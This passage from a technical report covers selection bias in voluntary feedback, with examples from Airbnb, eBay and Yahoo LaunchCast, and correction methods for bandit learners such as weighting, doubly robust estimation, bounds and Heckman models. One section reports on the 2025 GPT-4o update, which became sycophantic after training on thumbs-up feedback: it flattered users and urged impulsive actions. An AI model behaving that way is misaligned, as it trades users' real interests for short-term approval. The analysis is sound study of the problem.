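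Paying for reviews also changed who wrote them. Reviewed stays in the coupon group were shorter and cost about $34 less on average, presumably because $25 matters more to guests on a tight budget. Fradkin and Holtz found no sign in the guests' earlier ratings that the coupon had attracted harsher reviewers. They also found that, at any given star rating, reviews written for the coupon corresponded to worse stays than ordinary reviews did. Some guests evidently wrote a review for the coupon but were not frank in it, so the star ratings probably understate how much guests who would not review unpaid differed from those who would.

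In a second Airbnb experiment, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, studied a rule that hid guests' and hosts' reviews from each other until both had submitted one. The rule increased the number of reviews, reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. This is better evidence than eBay's that fear of retaliation distorts feedback, because Airbnb changed the rule and observed the effect. However, the lower ratings may reflect both more honest reviews from people who would have reviewed anyway and new reviews from people who would otherwise have kept quiet.

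The coupon's extra reviews did little to improve later guests' choices. They did not increase total nights sold, and later guests gave slightly lower ratings. More representative feedback can improve decisions only if it changes the figures that people or programs act on, and one frank review rarely changed what people saw on Airbnb. The site showed a listing's average rating only after it had three ratings, and rounded the average to the nearest half star. Many listings would also soon have received a review from someone else. By August 2016, 78% of listings in the coupon group had at least one review, compared with 73% of the others.

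### Songs that Yahoo's listeners chose to rate

LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, used listeners' ratings to decide which songs to play them. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 study in which visitors to a website rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had chosen to give while listening normally. Their main analysis covers 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs. All of them rated all ten random songs, so the random-song data for this group has no missing ratings.

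The version of the dataset that Yahoo released to researchers adds 10,000 other listeners. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, report that this version has about 250,000 ratings of songs that listeners chose themselves, covering under 2% of all possible listener-song pairs. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset*, treat four and five stars as positive. Their figures imply that about 40% of ratings for self-chosen songs are positive, compared with 9% of ratings for random songs.

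Missing ratings do not explain the whole difference between self-chosen and random songs. The odds of a positive rating are about 0.67 for self-chosen songs and 0.096 for random ones, a factor of seven. By the rule for visible odds given earlier, missing ratings alone could explain this only if listeners rated the songs they liked seven times as often as the rest.

The listeners' own account of their habits makes that implausible. Marlin and colleagues asked how often they rated a song they heard, depending on what they thought of it:

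| Opinion of the song | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Hate | 78% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Like | 73% |
| Love | 94% |

These self-reports come from people keen enough to join a study, but the differences are far too small to produce a sevenfold gap. Most of the gap probably arose because LaunchCast played people songs that suited their tastes, so they seldom had the chance to rate other songs. A change of mind is a less likely explanation, because about 1,700 ratings in the study were for songs the same person had rated before, and they agreed well with the earlier ratings.

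An advertising data set that Liu and colleagues also use shows how much the choice of what to display can affect clicks. Users clicked on about 11% of the advertisements chosen by ordinary ranking programs and about 1% of those chosen at random. The system logs clicks automatically, so the gap cannot come from users who liked an advertisement but declined to rate it.

Still, the survey is good evidence that opinions affect whether people rate. About 65% of listeners said their preferences influenced which songs they rated. Listeners were least likely to rate songs they had no strong feelings about, and the ratings show a similar pattern. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, examined 2,361 people who had rated at least 20 songs of their own choice. Their most common rating for these songs was one star, followed by five, whereas for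 the random songs, ratings became steadily rarer from one star to five.

Developers who test models only on self-chosen ratings can also pick the wrong model. Marlin and Zemel trained several prediction models on self-chosen ratings. Some assumed that ratings were missing at random, and others allowed the chance of a rating to depend on its value. A model that assumed missingness at random best predicted further self-chosen ratings, but the models that allowed for selective rating were better at predicting ratings of randomly selected songs.

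Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) give an extreme example in *Recommender Systems*, in which people rate only the items they consider worth five stars. A model trained on those ratings learns to predict five stars for everything. It makes no errors on a test set drawn from the same ratings, even if the unrated items all deserve one star. They note that real data can come close to this, since at one time about 90% of the ratings on YouTube were the maximum.

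### When unhappy users go missing, and when contented ones do

Voluntary ratings made eBay look better than it was, but they do not have this effect on every platform. Marlin and colleagues argue in their 2011 paper that the form of the bias depends on what people gain by rating. LaunchCast listeners could influence the music only by rating it, so they had a reason to rate both songs they loved and songs they hated. An eBay buyer with a mild complaint had little to gain by posting it and risked a bad rating from the seller in return.

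Satisfied people stop giving feedback when their praise has no effect. If MacGlashan and colleagues are right about the trainers in the previous section, people stop rewarding a program for what it already does reliably but keep commenting on its mistakes. A similar cause may explain why eBay buyers are reluctant to comment on sellers with high scores. Dellarocas and Wood suggest that buyers comment partly to help others, and one more compliment does little to help an established seller.

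Different feedback channels on the same platform can also miss different users. On eBay, formal disputes came from unhappy buyers, while public ratings came overwhelmingly from happy ones. A learner's training data would therefore consist almost entirely of failures if it used only disputes, and would contain almost no failures if it used only ratings. Combining the two would still not give a representative sample, because mildly disappointed buyers, who made up a fifth of the total, rarely left ratings and probably had little reason to open a dispute.

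Such habits can also distort an online learner's comparisons. Suppose one answer style provokes strong reactions and another leaves most people mildly satisfied. If people respond as LaunchCast's listeners said they did, the first style will collect more ratings, both good and bad. The average of those ratings could be too high or too low, depending on whether people who like the style or people who dislike it are more likely to respond.

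### Thumbs-up, thumbs-down and the GPT-4o update

Chatbots often collect voluntary feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI uses these ratings to teach its models how to apply its written principles for their behaviour. The feedback changes the model in large steps, not after every click. As of May 2025, the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025). This is still a form of online learning, since users' reactions to one version influence the next.

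On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward signal, a score used in training, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

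OpenAI's explanation concerns when people judge an answer and how much weight their ratings carry. A user may like an answer that encourages them to quit their job, then regret following it a month later. The thumbs-up records the first reaction, but the later judgement never reaches the learner. This later feedback is missing for all users, and would still be missing if everyone rated every answer on the spot.

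Selective response, in which users' satisfaction affects whether they rate an answer, would be a separate source of bias. Suppose that a plain answer satisfies 70% of users and a flattering one satisfies 60%. If 2% of users rate the plain answer whether or not they like it, about 70% of its ratings are positive. If 4% of the users satisfied by the flattering answer rate it, but only 2% of the others do, 75% of its ratings are positive. The flattering answer then gets a higher share of positive ratings even though it satisfies fewer users.

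These figures are invented, and selective response could equally have made the flattering answer look worse. If the irritated users had rated twice as often instead, only 43% of the flattering answer's ratings would be positive. The eBay and LaunchCast studies don't show which is more likely. Chatbot users don't have to fear retaliation for a thumbs-down, but they may also doubt that clicking it will change anything. OpenAI's explanation doesn't depend on any difference between users who clicked and those who didn't, so the episode is not evidence of selective response in either direction.

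The tests before the release do not settle the question either. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers had misgivings about the model, but the company released it because users had judged it favourably in A/B tests. Such a test shows each version to comparable groups of users, but the users who choose to rate each version may not be comparable. If the tests relied on the same voluntary feedback buttons as the training, any bias in who responded would have affected both, and the tests could have repeated the error from training. The testers' doubts cannot be compared directly with the users' judgements, because OpenAI had told the testers to concentrate on tone and style and given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

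OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by asking a random sample of users to judge both versions and persuading nearly all of them to answer. If these users had also preferred the flattering version, selective response could not have been the main reason for its good ratings. If they had preferred the other version, the ratings would have misrepresented even what users thought at the time.

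## When can recorded circumstances correct the bias?

Surveying a random sample of users, as OpenAI could have done, is expensive and not always necessary. When feedback is missing at random (MAR), an operator can correct the average using the replies already collected.

### Averaging by difficulty and weighting the replies

Take the assistant's short style, A, again, but suppose that only the difficulty of the question now affects whether people reply. Half of the questions are easy, and 20% of the users who ask them reply. The other half are hard, and only 5% reply. Style A satisfies 90% of users on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, which makes 70% overall. The developers compare it with a new style, C, which asks a clarifying question before answering. Style C satisfies 85% on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, or 75% overall. After 20,000 questions in each style, the learner can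 expect these replies:

| | Style A | Style C |
|---|---|---|
| Replies on easy questions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Positive replies on easy questions | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| Replies on hard questions | 500 | 500 |
| Positive replies on hard questions | 250 | 325 |
| Naive average | 82% | 81% |
| True satisfaction | 70% | 75% |

The naive average favours the worse style, because four-fifths of the replies concern easy questions although only half of the questions are easy.

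One remedy is to average within each level of difficulty and then combine the results in the proportions in which the questions arrive. For style A this gives ½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%. In general,

E[Y] = Σ P(X = x) × E[Y | X = x, O = 1],

where the sum runs over the possible circumstances x. The formula works because, under MAR, people who reply in given circumstances are as satisfied on average as people who don't. The proportions P(X = x) have to come from all the questions, so the program must record the difficulty even when the user stays silent.

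The other remedy, inverse propensity weighting, gives each reply a weight of one divided by its response propensity. A reply on an easy question counts for 1/0.2 = 5 users, and a reply on a hard one for 1/0.05 = 20. Style A's average is then (1,800 × 5 + 250 × 20) / 20,000 = 70%. If q(X) is the response propensity in circumstances X, the reason is that

E[OY / q(X) | X] = E[O | X] × E[Y | X] / q(X) = E[Y | X].

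The first step follows from MAR, under which reply and judgement are independent given X. The second step holds because E[O | X] = q(X).

Both remedies require that people in all circumstances have some chance of replying. If nobody replied on hard questions, there would be no such replies to average or weight. The correction also makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for style A's naive average and about 1.2 for its corrected average. More than nine-tenths of the corrected average's variance comes from the 500 replies on hard questions.

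Mahrooghi and colleagues note that the two remedies give identical results when there are only a few categories and the operator estimates each category's propensity as the share of its users who replied. The results differ when the program records so many circumstances (topic, length, hour, device) that most combinations have hardly any replies. The operator then needs a model that predicts either satisfaction or the chance of a reply. The reply model is easier to check, because the operator knows whether each user replied but knows satisfaction only for those who did.

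### Why one correct model is enough

An operator who has both models can combine them in a doubly robust estimator. Let m(X) be the predicted satisfaction and q̂(X) the estimated response propensity. The estimator is the average, over all conversations, of

m(X) + O × (Y − m(X)) / q̂(X).

The estimate includes a prediction for every user. For users who reply, it also includes the prediction's error, weighted up to represent similar users who didn't reply.

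To see what happens when a model is wrong, take all conversations with the same circumstances X, and let μ(X) be their true average satisfaction. A share q(X) of these users reply, and under MAR their average judgement is μ(X). The estimator therefore averages

m(X) + (q(X) / q̂(X)) × (μ(X) − m(X)),

and its error is

(q(X) / q̂(X) − 1) × (μ(X) − m(X)).

The first factor is zero if the propensities are right, and the second is zero if the predictions are right. The product is zero in either case, so only one of the two models needs to be correct. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove the same result by treating the two cases separately.

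Suppose the operator has the right propensities but predicts 82% satisfaction with style A on every question. The weighted errors raise the estimate by 8 points to 90% on easy questions and lower it by 32 points to 50% on hard ones, for an overall estimate of 70%. Now suppose the predictions are right but the operator assumes a 12.5% chance of a reply for every question. The prediction errors average out to zero at each level of difficulty, so the estimate is again 70%. If the operator makes both mistakes, the estimate is 82%, the same as the naive average.

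In practice both models are usually somewhat wrong. If the operator overestimates satisfaction on hard questions by 10 points and estimates the response propensity for those questions at 6.25% instead of 5%, the combined estimate is only 2 points too high. The error can be much larger when the estimated propensity is far too low. At 1% instead of 5%, the same 10-point overestimate makes the combined estimate 40 points too low, at 10% instead of the true 50%. The satisfaction model alone would have given 60%, which is much closer.

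*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same principle to training language models from preferences. Its method works if either the model of human preferences or the reference model used in training is correct. This protects against errors in modelling the judgements people give, but does not address missing feedback.

### What missing replies do to regret

For a bandit learner, Mahrooghi and colleagues work out how much regret is unavoidable under each kind of missingness. When feedback is missing completely at random (MCAR), with K arms and a response propensity γ, their version of UCB has expected regret of at most the order of

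√(αKT log T / γ).

No learner can guarantee better than the order of √(KT / γ), so ordinary UCB is close to the best possible. If a quarter of users reply, the bound is twice as large as if everyone did. It still grows more slowly than the number of decisions T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

Under MAR, a learner that ignores the recorded circumstances loses this guarantee. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that for any such learner there is a problem on which its regret is linear. Their proof constructs two arms that differ greatly in quality but produce identical replies.

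A small version of the construction shows how this can happen. One style solves 90% of users' problems and another solves 10%, and users are satisfied exactly when their problem is solved. Users are more likely to reply when the result surprises them. For each style, 10% reply after its usual result and 90% after the opposite result. Out of 1,000 conversations in the better style, 90 of the 900 satisfied users reply, and so do 90 of the 100 dissatisfied users. Out of 1,000 in the worse style, 90 of the 100 satisfied users reply, and so do 90 of the 900 dissatisfied users. For each style, the learner receives 180 replies, half of them positive.

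Swapping the two styles would not change the learner's data. Whatever rule it follows, it must therefore lose an average of at least 0.4 satisfied users per conversation in one of the two arrangements. A program that recorded whether each problem was solved, perhaps by noting whether the user asked again, could quickly tell the styles apart. This case is extreme because the recorded variable reveals the user's judgement. The theorem shows that a blind learner can have linear regret, but not that it usually will.

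Whether a problem was solved also differs from difficulty in that it depends on the chosen style. The learner then has to work out how common each circumstance is separately for each arm. Mahrooghi and colleagues give a UCB rule that does this. It averages the replies within each circumstance, combines these averages in the right proportions, and adds a bonus that is large when any common circumstance has few replies. Its regret is at most of the order of the MCAR bound, with 1/γ replaced by the average over arms of

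Σ P(x | a) / γ(x, a),

where P(x | a) is how often circumstance x occurs with arm a and γ(x, a) is the response propensity there. For style A the sum is 0.5/0.2 + 0.5/0.05 = 12.5. If the same number of replies were spread evenly over easy and hard questions, it would be 1/0.125 = 8. The uneven replies therefore raise the bound by a quarter (√(12.5/8) = 1.25), even after the learner has removed the bias.

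Sometimes the record of the circumstances is lost too. If this happens to half of the records, regardless of what they contain, the sum doubles. The Skype records described earlier would not meet this condition, because bad connections destroyed them more often than good connections did.

These bounds are of limited practical use because they hold only for "sufficiently large" T. The proof requires log T to exceed 4α/(γ²p) for every circumstance, where p is how often the circumstance occurs. For style A's hard questions, log T must exceed 3,200, so T would have nearly 1,400 digits. The method may well work for much smaller T, since the condition comes from how the proof is built, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

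The paper's simulation does not settle the matter. UCB's regret grew almost linearly and the corrected rule did much better, which Mahrooghi and colleagues attribute to bias in UCB's estimates. But as they describe the set-up, the best arm's average was at least 0.2 above every other arm's, and the response propensities all lay between 0.8 and 1. Differences in propensity that small can shift an average by only about 0.02, too little to change which arm looks best. Something else, such as how much each rule explored, must account for at least part of the difference in performance.

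### A learner with a doubly robust estimate

*Sequential Decision Problems with Missing Feedback* (Palomba, 2025) replaces the naive average in UCB with a doubly robust estimate. In the resulting algorithm, DR-UCB, every use of an arm contributes to the estimate, whether or not feedback arrives.

Palomba simulated two arms over 5,000 rounds. In each round the program recorded one circumstance, a number that raised both the reward and the chance that the reward was observed. Palomba calls this "reward-dependent" missingness, but in this report's terms it is missing at random (MAR), because the recorded circumstance fully explains the link between the reward and whether it was observed.

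| | Worse arm | Better arm |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response propensity | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Value that the naive average approaches | 1.16 | 1.08 |

Selection raises the worse arm's observed average more because that arm gets fewer replies. Only the most favourable quarter of its cases tends to be visible, which raises its average by 0.66. Nine-tenths of the better arm's cases are visible, so its average rises by only 0.08.

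After 5,000 rounds, ordinary UCB picked the better arm only about a quarter of the time, and Palomba expects that share to fall slowly towards zero. The decline is slow because 1.16 and 1.08 are so close that UCB takes a long time to settle on the wrong arm. DR-UCB soon chose the better arm almost every time. Its estimates centred on the true values, though they varied more than those of a learner that saw every reward, particularly for the arm with few replies.

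Palomba also ran UCB with the same true averages and propensities, but with replies unrelated to rewards. UCB then found the better arm, but more slowly than with complete feedback.

The guarantee for DR-UCB is that its regret grows roughly as √T, which is nearly the best possible. It rests on several assumptions:

- The recorded circumstances account for any link between reward and reply, and every response propensity is above some fixed minimum.
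- At least one of the two models, of rewards or of replies, approaches the truth as data accumulate.
- The estimated propensities never fall below a fixed minimum either.
- The models are fitted on data other than the replies they are used to correct. Palomba suggests using a second, similar learner's data or leaving out the latest observation.
- The errors of the two models, multiplied together, shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has used the arm.

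An operator can arrange the third and fourth of these. The last is harder to meet with flexible models, which are more likely than simple ones to approach the truth but usually need more data to do so. The error formula given earlier also shows that one wrong model slows the estimate's improvement even when the other is right. If the propensities stay wrong, the first factor never shrinks, and the estimate improves only as fast as the satisfaction model does.

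The simulation satisfied the first assumption by design, so it shows that the method works when replies are missing at random (MAR), but not how often real feedback is MAR. DR-UCB is also designed to find a single arm for everyone, and Palomba leaves to future work the case where the learner chooses an arm according to the situation.

### Too few replies on hard questions

A learner that does choose by situation can treat easy and hard questions as separate bandit problems. The reply rate is constant within each, so the naive average is unbiased and ordinary UCB works. But hard questions still get only a quarter as many replies. Suppose the assistant answers a million questions of each kind, and the gap between two styles is 0.1 in both. By the rough calculation used earlier for UCB, with α = 2, the learner would use the worse style for about 5,900 easy questions and 20,300 hard ones.

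In small experiments, missing outcomes can distort a learner's choices even when they introduce no bias. Chen and colleagues simulated clinical trials of two treatments with 82 to 526 patients. Up to half of the outcomes for a treatment were missing, regardless of the result, and the learner ignored the missing ones. In one 200-patient trial, both treatments succeeded 90% of the time, but half of the outcomes were missing for one of them. The greedy rule, which follows the current estimates alone, gave about 63% of patients the fully observed treatment. UCB gave that treatment to only about 34%, because its bonus favored the treatment with fewer observed outcomes. The treatments were equally effective, so the number of patients given each one was not evidence of which was better.

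When one treatment is better, an algorithm's tendency to favour treatments with missing outcomes can hurt patients. In simulations with success rates of 10% and 20%, UCB gave the better treatment to only about half of the 526 patients when half of the worse treatment's outcomes were missing. Thompson sampling, which picks each treatment with a probability that reflects how likely it is to be the best, was hardly affected in most of the simulations.

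Chen and colleagues also tried replacing each missing outcome with a success or failure drawn at random according to the arm's current success rate. This largely restored the balance for UCB and Thompson sampling. It did not work for the greedy rule, whose estimates were often too inaccurate to fill the gaps. Another rule, the Gittins index, performed worse with this method. With success rates of 80% and 90% and half of the outcomes missing, the share of patients on the better treatment fell from about 90% to 80%.

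Filling gaps in this way would not help with style A either. The program would draw the silent users' answers from the visible rate of 82%, so the average would stay at 82%. To correct the bias, it would have to fill the gaps separately for easy and hard questions, which amounts to averaging by difficulty.

Most large systems fit one model to all the replies instead of keeping a separate average for each situation. Such a model can be wrong even if it takes difficulty into account. Suppose it uses a single difference between styles A and C for all questions, but style C is really 5 points worse on easy questions and 15 points better on hard ones. Since 80% of the replies concern easy questions, the best-fitting difference is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 15 = −1 point, and the system uses style A for everything. If each reply is weighted by one over its response propensity, easy and hard questions count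 equally, the difference becomes +5 points, and the system uses style C instead.

A model that allowed the difference to vary would do better still, satisfying 77.5% of users by using A for easy questions and C for hard ones. But it would have to learn to use C for hard questions from the few replies those questions receive.

### Weighting users' feedback on language models

A reward model is a shared model of this kind, and developers rely on it even for topics on which users seldom comment. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose training reward models on clicks, copied answers and upvotes, which are much cheaper than paid annotation. They estimate the probability that a user gives feedback on an answer, and weight each training example by the inverse of that probability. An upvote therefore counts for more on the kinds of answer that users rarely rate. A separate part of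 the method corrects for mistaken feedback.

Language models trained with the resulting reward models did better on two safety tests, by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed. The reward models were tested on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which are public collections of rated answers. These collections don't record which users of a real chatbot would have kept silent, so good results on them don't show whether the estimated propensities would be right in practice. The method also needs feedback that expresses a judgement. A missing click doesn't, because a satisfied user may simply not copy the answer, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*.

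*CausalRM* tries to remove a bias that is harder to correct: users tend to give feedback on answers they feel strongly about. If some answers provoke strong feelings in everyone, the text of the answer may predict the reply rate, and weighting can correct for it. But when two users read the same answer, only the one who hates it may respond. A propensity estimated from the answer is the same for both users, so weighting cannot remove that part of the bias.

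Correcting only part of the bias can make the estimate worse. In the style A example, the reply rates are 20% on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. If dissatisfied users at each level of difficulty are also twice as likely to reply as satisfied ones, satisfaction among those who reply is 82% on easy questions and 33% on hard ones. The naive average is 72%, close to the true 70%, because the excess of replies to easy questions happens to offset the excess of replies from dissatisfied users. Correcting for difficulty removes only the first excess, so the estimate drops to 58%, and the operator could not tell from the replies alone which estimate is more accurate.

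### When propensities are wrong or tiny

Even when feedback is MAR, weighting is only as accurate as the propensities it uses. Suppose the response propensity on style A's hard questions is 5%, but the operator estimates it at 10%. Each of those replies then counts for 10 users instead of 20, and estimated satisfaction falls from 70% to 57.5%. If the operator estimates the propensity at 2%, estimated satisfaction rises to 107.5%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of conversations prevents estimates above 100%, but the two estimates are still wrong, at 77% and 61%.

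An online learner's estimated propensities are especially likely to be wrong, because changes in its behavior can alter how often people reply. If trainers stop praising what a program does reliably, as MacGlashan and colleagues suggest they do, propensities estimated from an early version will be too high for a later one. The operator can detect this by comparing predicted and actual reply rates for each version, if each has been in use long enough.

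Very small propensities make the estimate unreliable even when they are exactly right. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 questions are of a kind on which only one user in a thousand replies. The program can expect one reply, which will count for 1,000 users. There is a 37% chance that nobody replies, in which case the estimate is the same as if all 1,000 users were dissatisfied. If two users reply favourably, the program counts 2,000 satisfied users when there are only 1,000 in the group. Each favourable reply raises the overall figure by 5 percentage points. The weighted average is correct over many repetitions, but the program has data from only one.

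Cruder propensities can work better than exact ones. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* tested this on simulated records of recommended items, where users were less likely to give feedback on items lower down the screen. Weighting by the true propensities gave unbiased estimates, but they varied widely when position mattered most. Weighting by the average feedback rate for each position, across all users, introduced some bias but gave the lowest total error. Its mean squared error was about 88% lower than that of an estimate that ignored the missing feedback.

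Another common precaution is to set a floor under the propensities, as DR-UCB does. With a floor of 1%, a favourable reply from the rare group would move the overall figure by only half a point, but the program would count that group at about a tenth of its real size. Palomba's guarantee avoids this problem only by assuming that no true propensity lies below the floor.

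## What can be learned when silence depends on the judgement itself?

Averaging by difficulty and weighting the replies both assume that users who stay silent are as satisfied as users who reply in the same recorded circumstances. This assumption is false when feedback is missing not at random (MNAR), and an operator can't discover the error from the replies alone. Any correction needs either an assumption about the silent users or other evidence of what they thought.

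### Different truths behind the same replies

Out of 1,000 conversations in the assistant's style A, 70 users reply that they are satisfied, 90 reply that they are not, and 840 stay silent. In the original example 70% of users are satisfied, but other truths would produce exactly the same replies:

| True satisfaction | Satisfied users who reply | Dissatisfied users who reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 11% |
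| 43.75% | 16% | 16% |
| 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 8% | 90% |

In every row, 7% of all users send a positive reply and 9% send a negative one. The naive average is right in the second row, where feedback is missing completely at random (MCAR). But because the reply rates are the same in every row, no statistical test can distinguish that row from the others, however long the assistant runs.

There are three unknowns (the share of satisfied users and the two reply rates) but only two observed quantities (the shares of positive and negative replies). Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observable data determines its value. Mahrooghi and colleagues point out that the average rewards of a bandit's arms are not identifiable when replies can go missing for any reason. Recording the difficulty of each question doesn't help, because the same ambiguity remains among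 the easy questions and among the hard ones. DR-UCB doesn't help either, because Palomba assumes that recorded circumstances explain the link between reward and reply.

The ambiguity guarantees linear regret in some cases, as with a learner that ignores the recorded circumstances. Suppose style B satisfies 60% of users, and the learner can't tell whether style A satisfies 70% or 43.75%. The best compromise is to use A about 38% of the time, which loses about 0.06 satisfied users per conversation whichever rate is correct.

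### Worst-case bounds

An operator who is unwilling to assume anything about the silent users can still work out how wrong the average could be. The method, which comes from the economist Charles Manski, is to give every silent user the lowest possible reward and then the highest:

lower bound = P(O=1) × E[Y | O=1] + P(O=0) × lowest reward

upper bound = P(O=1) × E[Y | O=1] + P(O=0) × highest reward

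For style A, the lower bound is 0.16 × 43.75% = 7% and the upper bound is 7% + 84% = 91%. For style B, the bounds are 6% and 96%. The true figures of 70% and 60% fall within these bounds, but the bounds don't show which style is better.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) shows that these bounds are "sharp", meaning that the data can't rule out any value between them. The distance between the bounds is the share of silent users times the range of the rating scale, so collecting more conversations doesn't narrow it unless the reply rate rises. In Airbnb's coupon experiment, the reviews from the group without coupons put the average for all guests between 1.8 and 4.9 stars. The extra reviews in the coupon group narrow the range to between 2.3 and 4.8 stars. Airbnb assigned the coupons to listings at random, so the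 narrower range is a fair guide to both groups.

Bounds are guaranteed to separate two arms only when almost everyone replies. If the gap between two styles is 0.1, for example, their bounds can't overlap when fewer than 5% of each style's users are silent. Few chatbots have a reply rate anywhere near that high.

Wide bounds can still be safer to use than a biased average. *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data* (2023) tested this with about 15,000 simulated records that had survived a selective filter. A bandit learner that received bounds on each arm from these records had lower regret over its own 15,000 rounds than a standard learner that started from nothing. Learners that took the biased averages at face value did worse than the standard one. The bounds there only gave the learner a head start, after which it collected feedback of its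 own. (Lancewicki and colleagues build bounds of a similar kind into a learner that has to cope with delays.)

### Modelling the decision to reply

Economists face the same problem when they study wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treats the bias as the result of omitting a variable from the analysis, and estimates that variable in a separate first step.

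Suppose users have a satisfaction score from 0 to 10 in mind, and reply if their inclination to do so is strong enough. Heckman's usual model assumes that the unexplained parts of the score and of the inclination follow a joint normal distribution. The average score among people who reply is then

true average + k × λ, with λ = φ(c) / Φ(c).

Here Φ(c) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of c, φ(c) is the height of the curve at c, and c is chosen so that Φ(c) equals the response propensity. The constant k is positive if satisfied people are more inclined to reply and negative if dissatisfied people are. The first step estimates each user's response propensity and converts it into λ. The second fits a regression to the observed scores with λ as an extra explanatory variable, which yields k and the corrected average.

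For example, suppose half of the users reply when the rating buttons are large and 16% reply when they are small. The average observed score is 6.20 with large buttons and 5.48 with small ones. At these reply rates λ is 0.80 and 1.52, so

true average + 0.80k = 6.20

true average + 1.52k = 5.48,

which gives k = −1 and a true average of 7. The worst-case bounds from the group with large buttons run from 3.1 to 8.1, so most of the precision comes from the assumptions.

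One assumption is that the size of the buttons affects whether people reply but not how satisfied they are. Without such a variable, the correction depends entirely on the assumption of a normal distribution, as MethodAtlas' *Heckman Selection Model* notes. That assumption is weak support. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) gives cases where the average is not identifiable even though the outcome is normal and the chance of a reply follows a standard logistic curve.

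The normal model also implies that the chance of a reply rises or falls steadily with the score. On LaunchCast and eBay, however, people with middling opinions were the least likely to give feedback. Chen and colleagues cite research with the opposite pattern for income, in which the lowest and highest earners were the least likely to report their earnings. A model with a single k can't represent either pattern.

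In *Online Learning with Sample Selection Bias* (*Operations Research*, 2025), Singhvi and Singhvi build Heckman's two steps into a bandit learner. They consider platforms where a user first decides whether to click on a recommendation and then, for example, how much to donate. The platform learns the amount only if the user clicks. They show that learners that normally perform well have linear regret in this setting. Their own algorithm estimates the two decisions separately and then chooses a recommendation much as UCB does. Its regret grows roughly as √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. It also did much better than existing learners on donation data from GoFundMe.

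Separate models are useful there because different factors drive the two decisions. According to USC Marshall's *Increasing Charity Donations*, income predicts how much people give but not necessarily whether they click. The same article compares donations to film ratings, which only people who have watched the film can give. The comparison leaves out viewers who watched the film but didn't rate it. An operator could treat rating as the first decision and satisfaction as the second, but the guarantee would then depend on Heckman's assumptions holding for people's rating habits.

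### A clue that silent users leave behind

Silent users often leave other traces. The assistant's operator can see who comes back the next day, whether or not they rated anything. Suppose 80% of satisfied users return and 40% of dissatisfied ones do, and that among equally satisfied users, those who replied and those who stayed silent return at the same rate. The operator doesn't know the true satisfaction but can record these shares of all style A users:

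| | Returned | Did not return |
|---|---|---|
| Replied, satisfied | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Replied, dissatisfied | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Silent | 58.8% | 25.2% |

Let a be the number of silent satisfied users for every satisfied user who replied, and b the same number for dissatisfied users. Silent satisfied users return as often as satisfied users who replied, so they make up 0.056a of all users in the first column and 0.014a in the second. The same reasoning applies to the dissatisfied. Together they have to account for everyone who was silent:

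0.056a + 0.036b = 0.588

0.014a + 0.054b = 0.252

The solution is a = 9 and b = 7/3. Each satisfied user who replied therefore represents ten satisfied users, so true satisfaction is 10 × 7% = 70%. The operator also recovers the reply rates, which are 1/10 for satisfied users and 3/10 for dissatisfied ones.

Miao and colleagues call a clue like this a shadow variable. It must be related to the judgement but, once the judgement is known, unrelated to whether the person replies. In the yes-or-no case, they count five unknowns, which are the three earlier unknowns plus the two return rates. There are also five independent facts in the table, because its six entries must add up to 100%.

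They also describe a study of children's mental health in Connecticut in which some teachers did not send in their assessments. Whether a teacher replied may have depended on what they would have reported. The researchers had a report from a parent of every child. Parents and teachers probably largely agree, but once the teacher's own opinion is accounted for, the parent's opinion is unlikely to affect whether the teacher replies.

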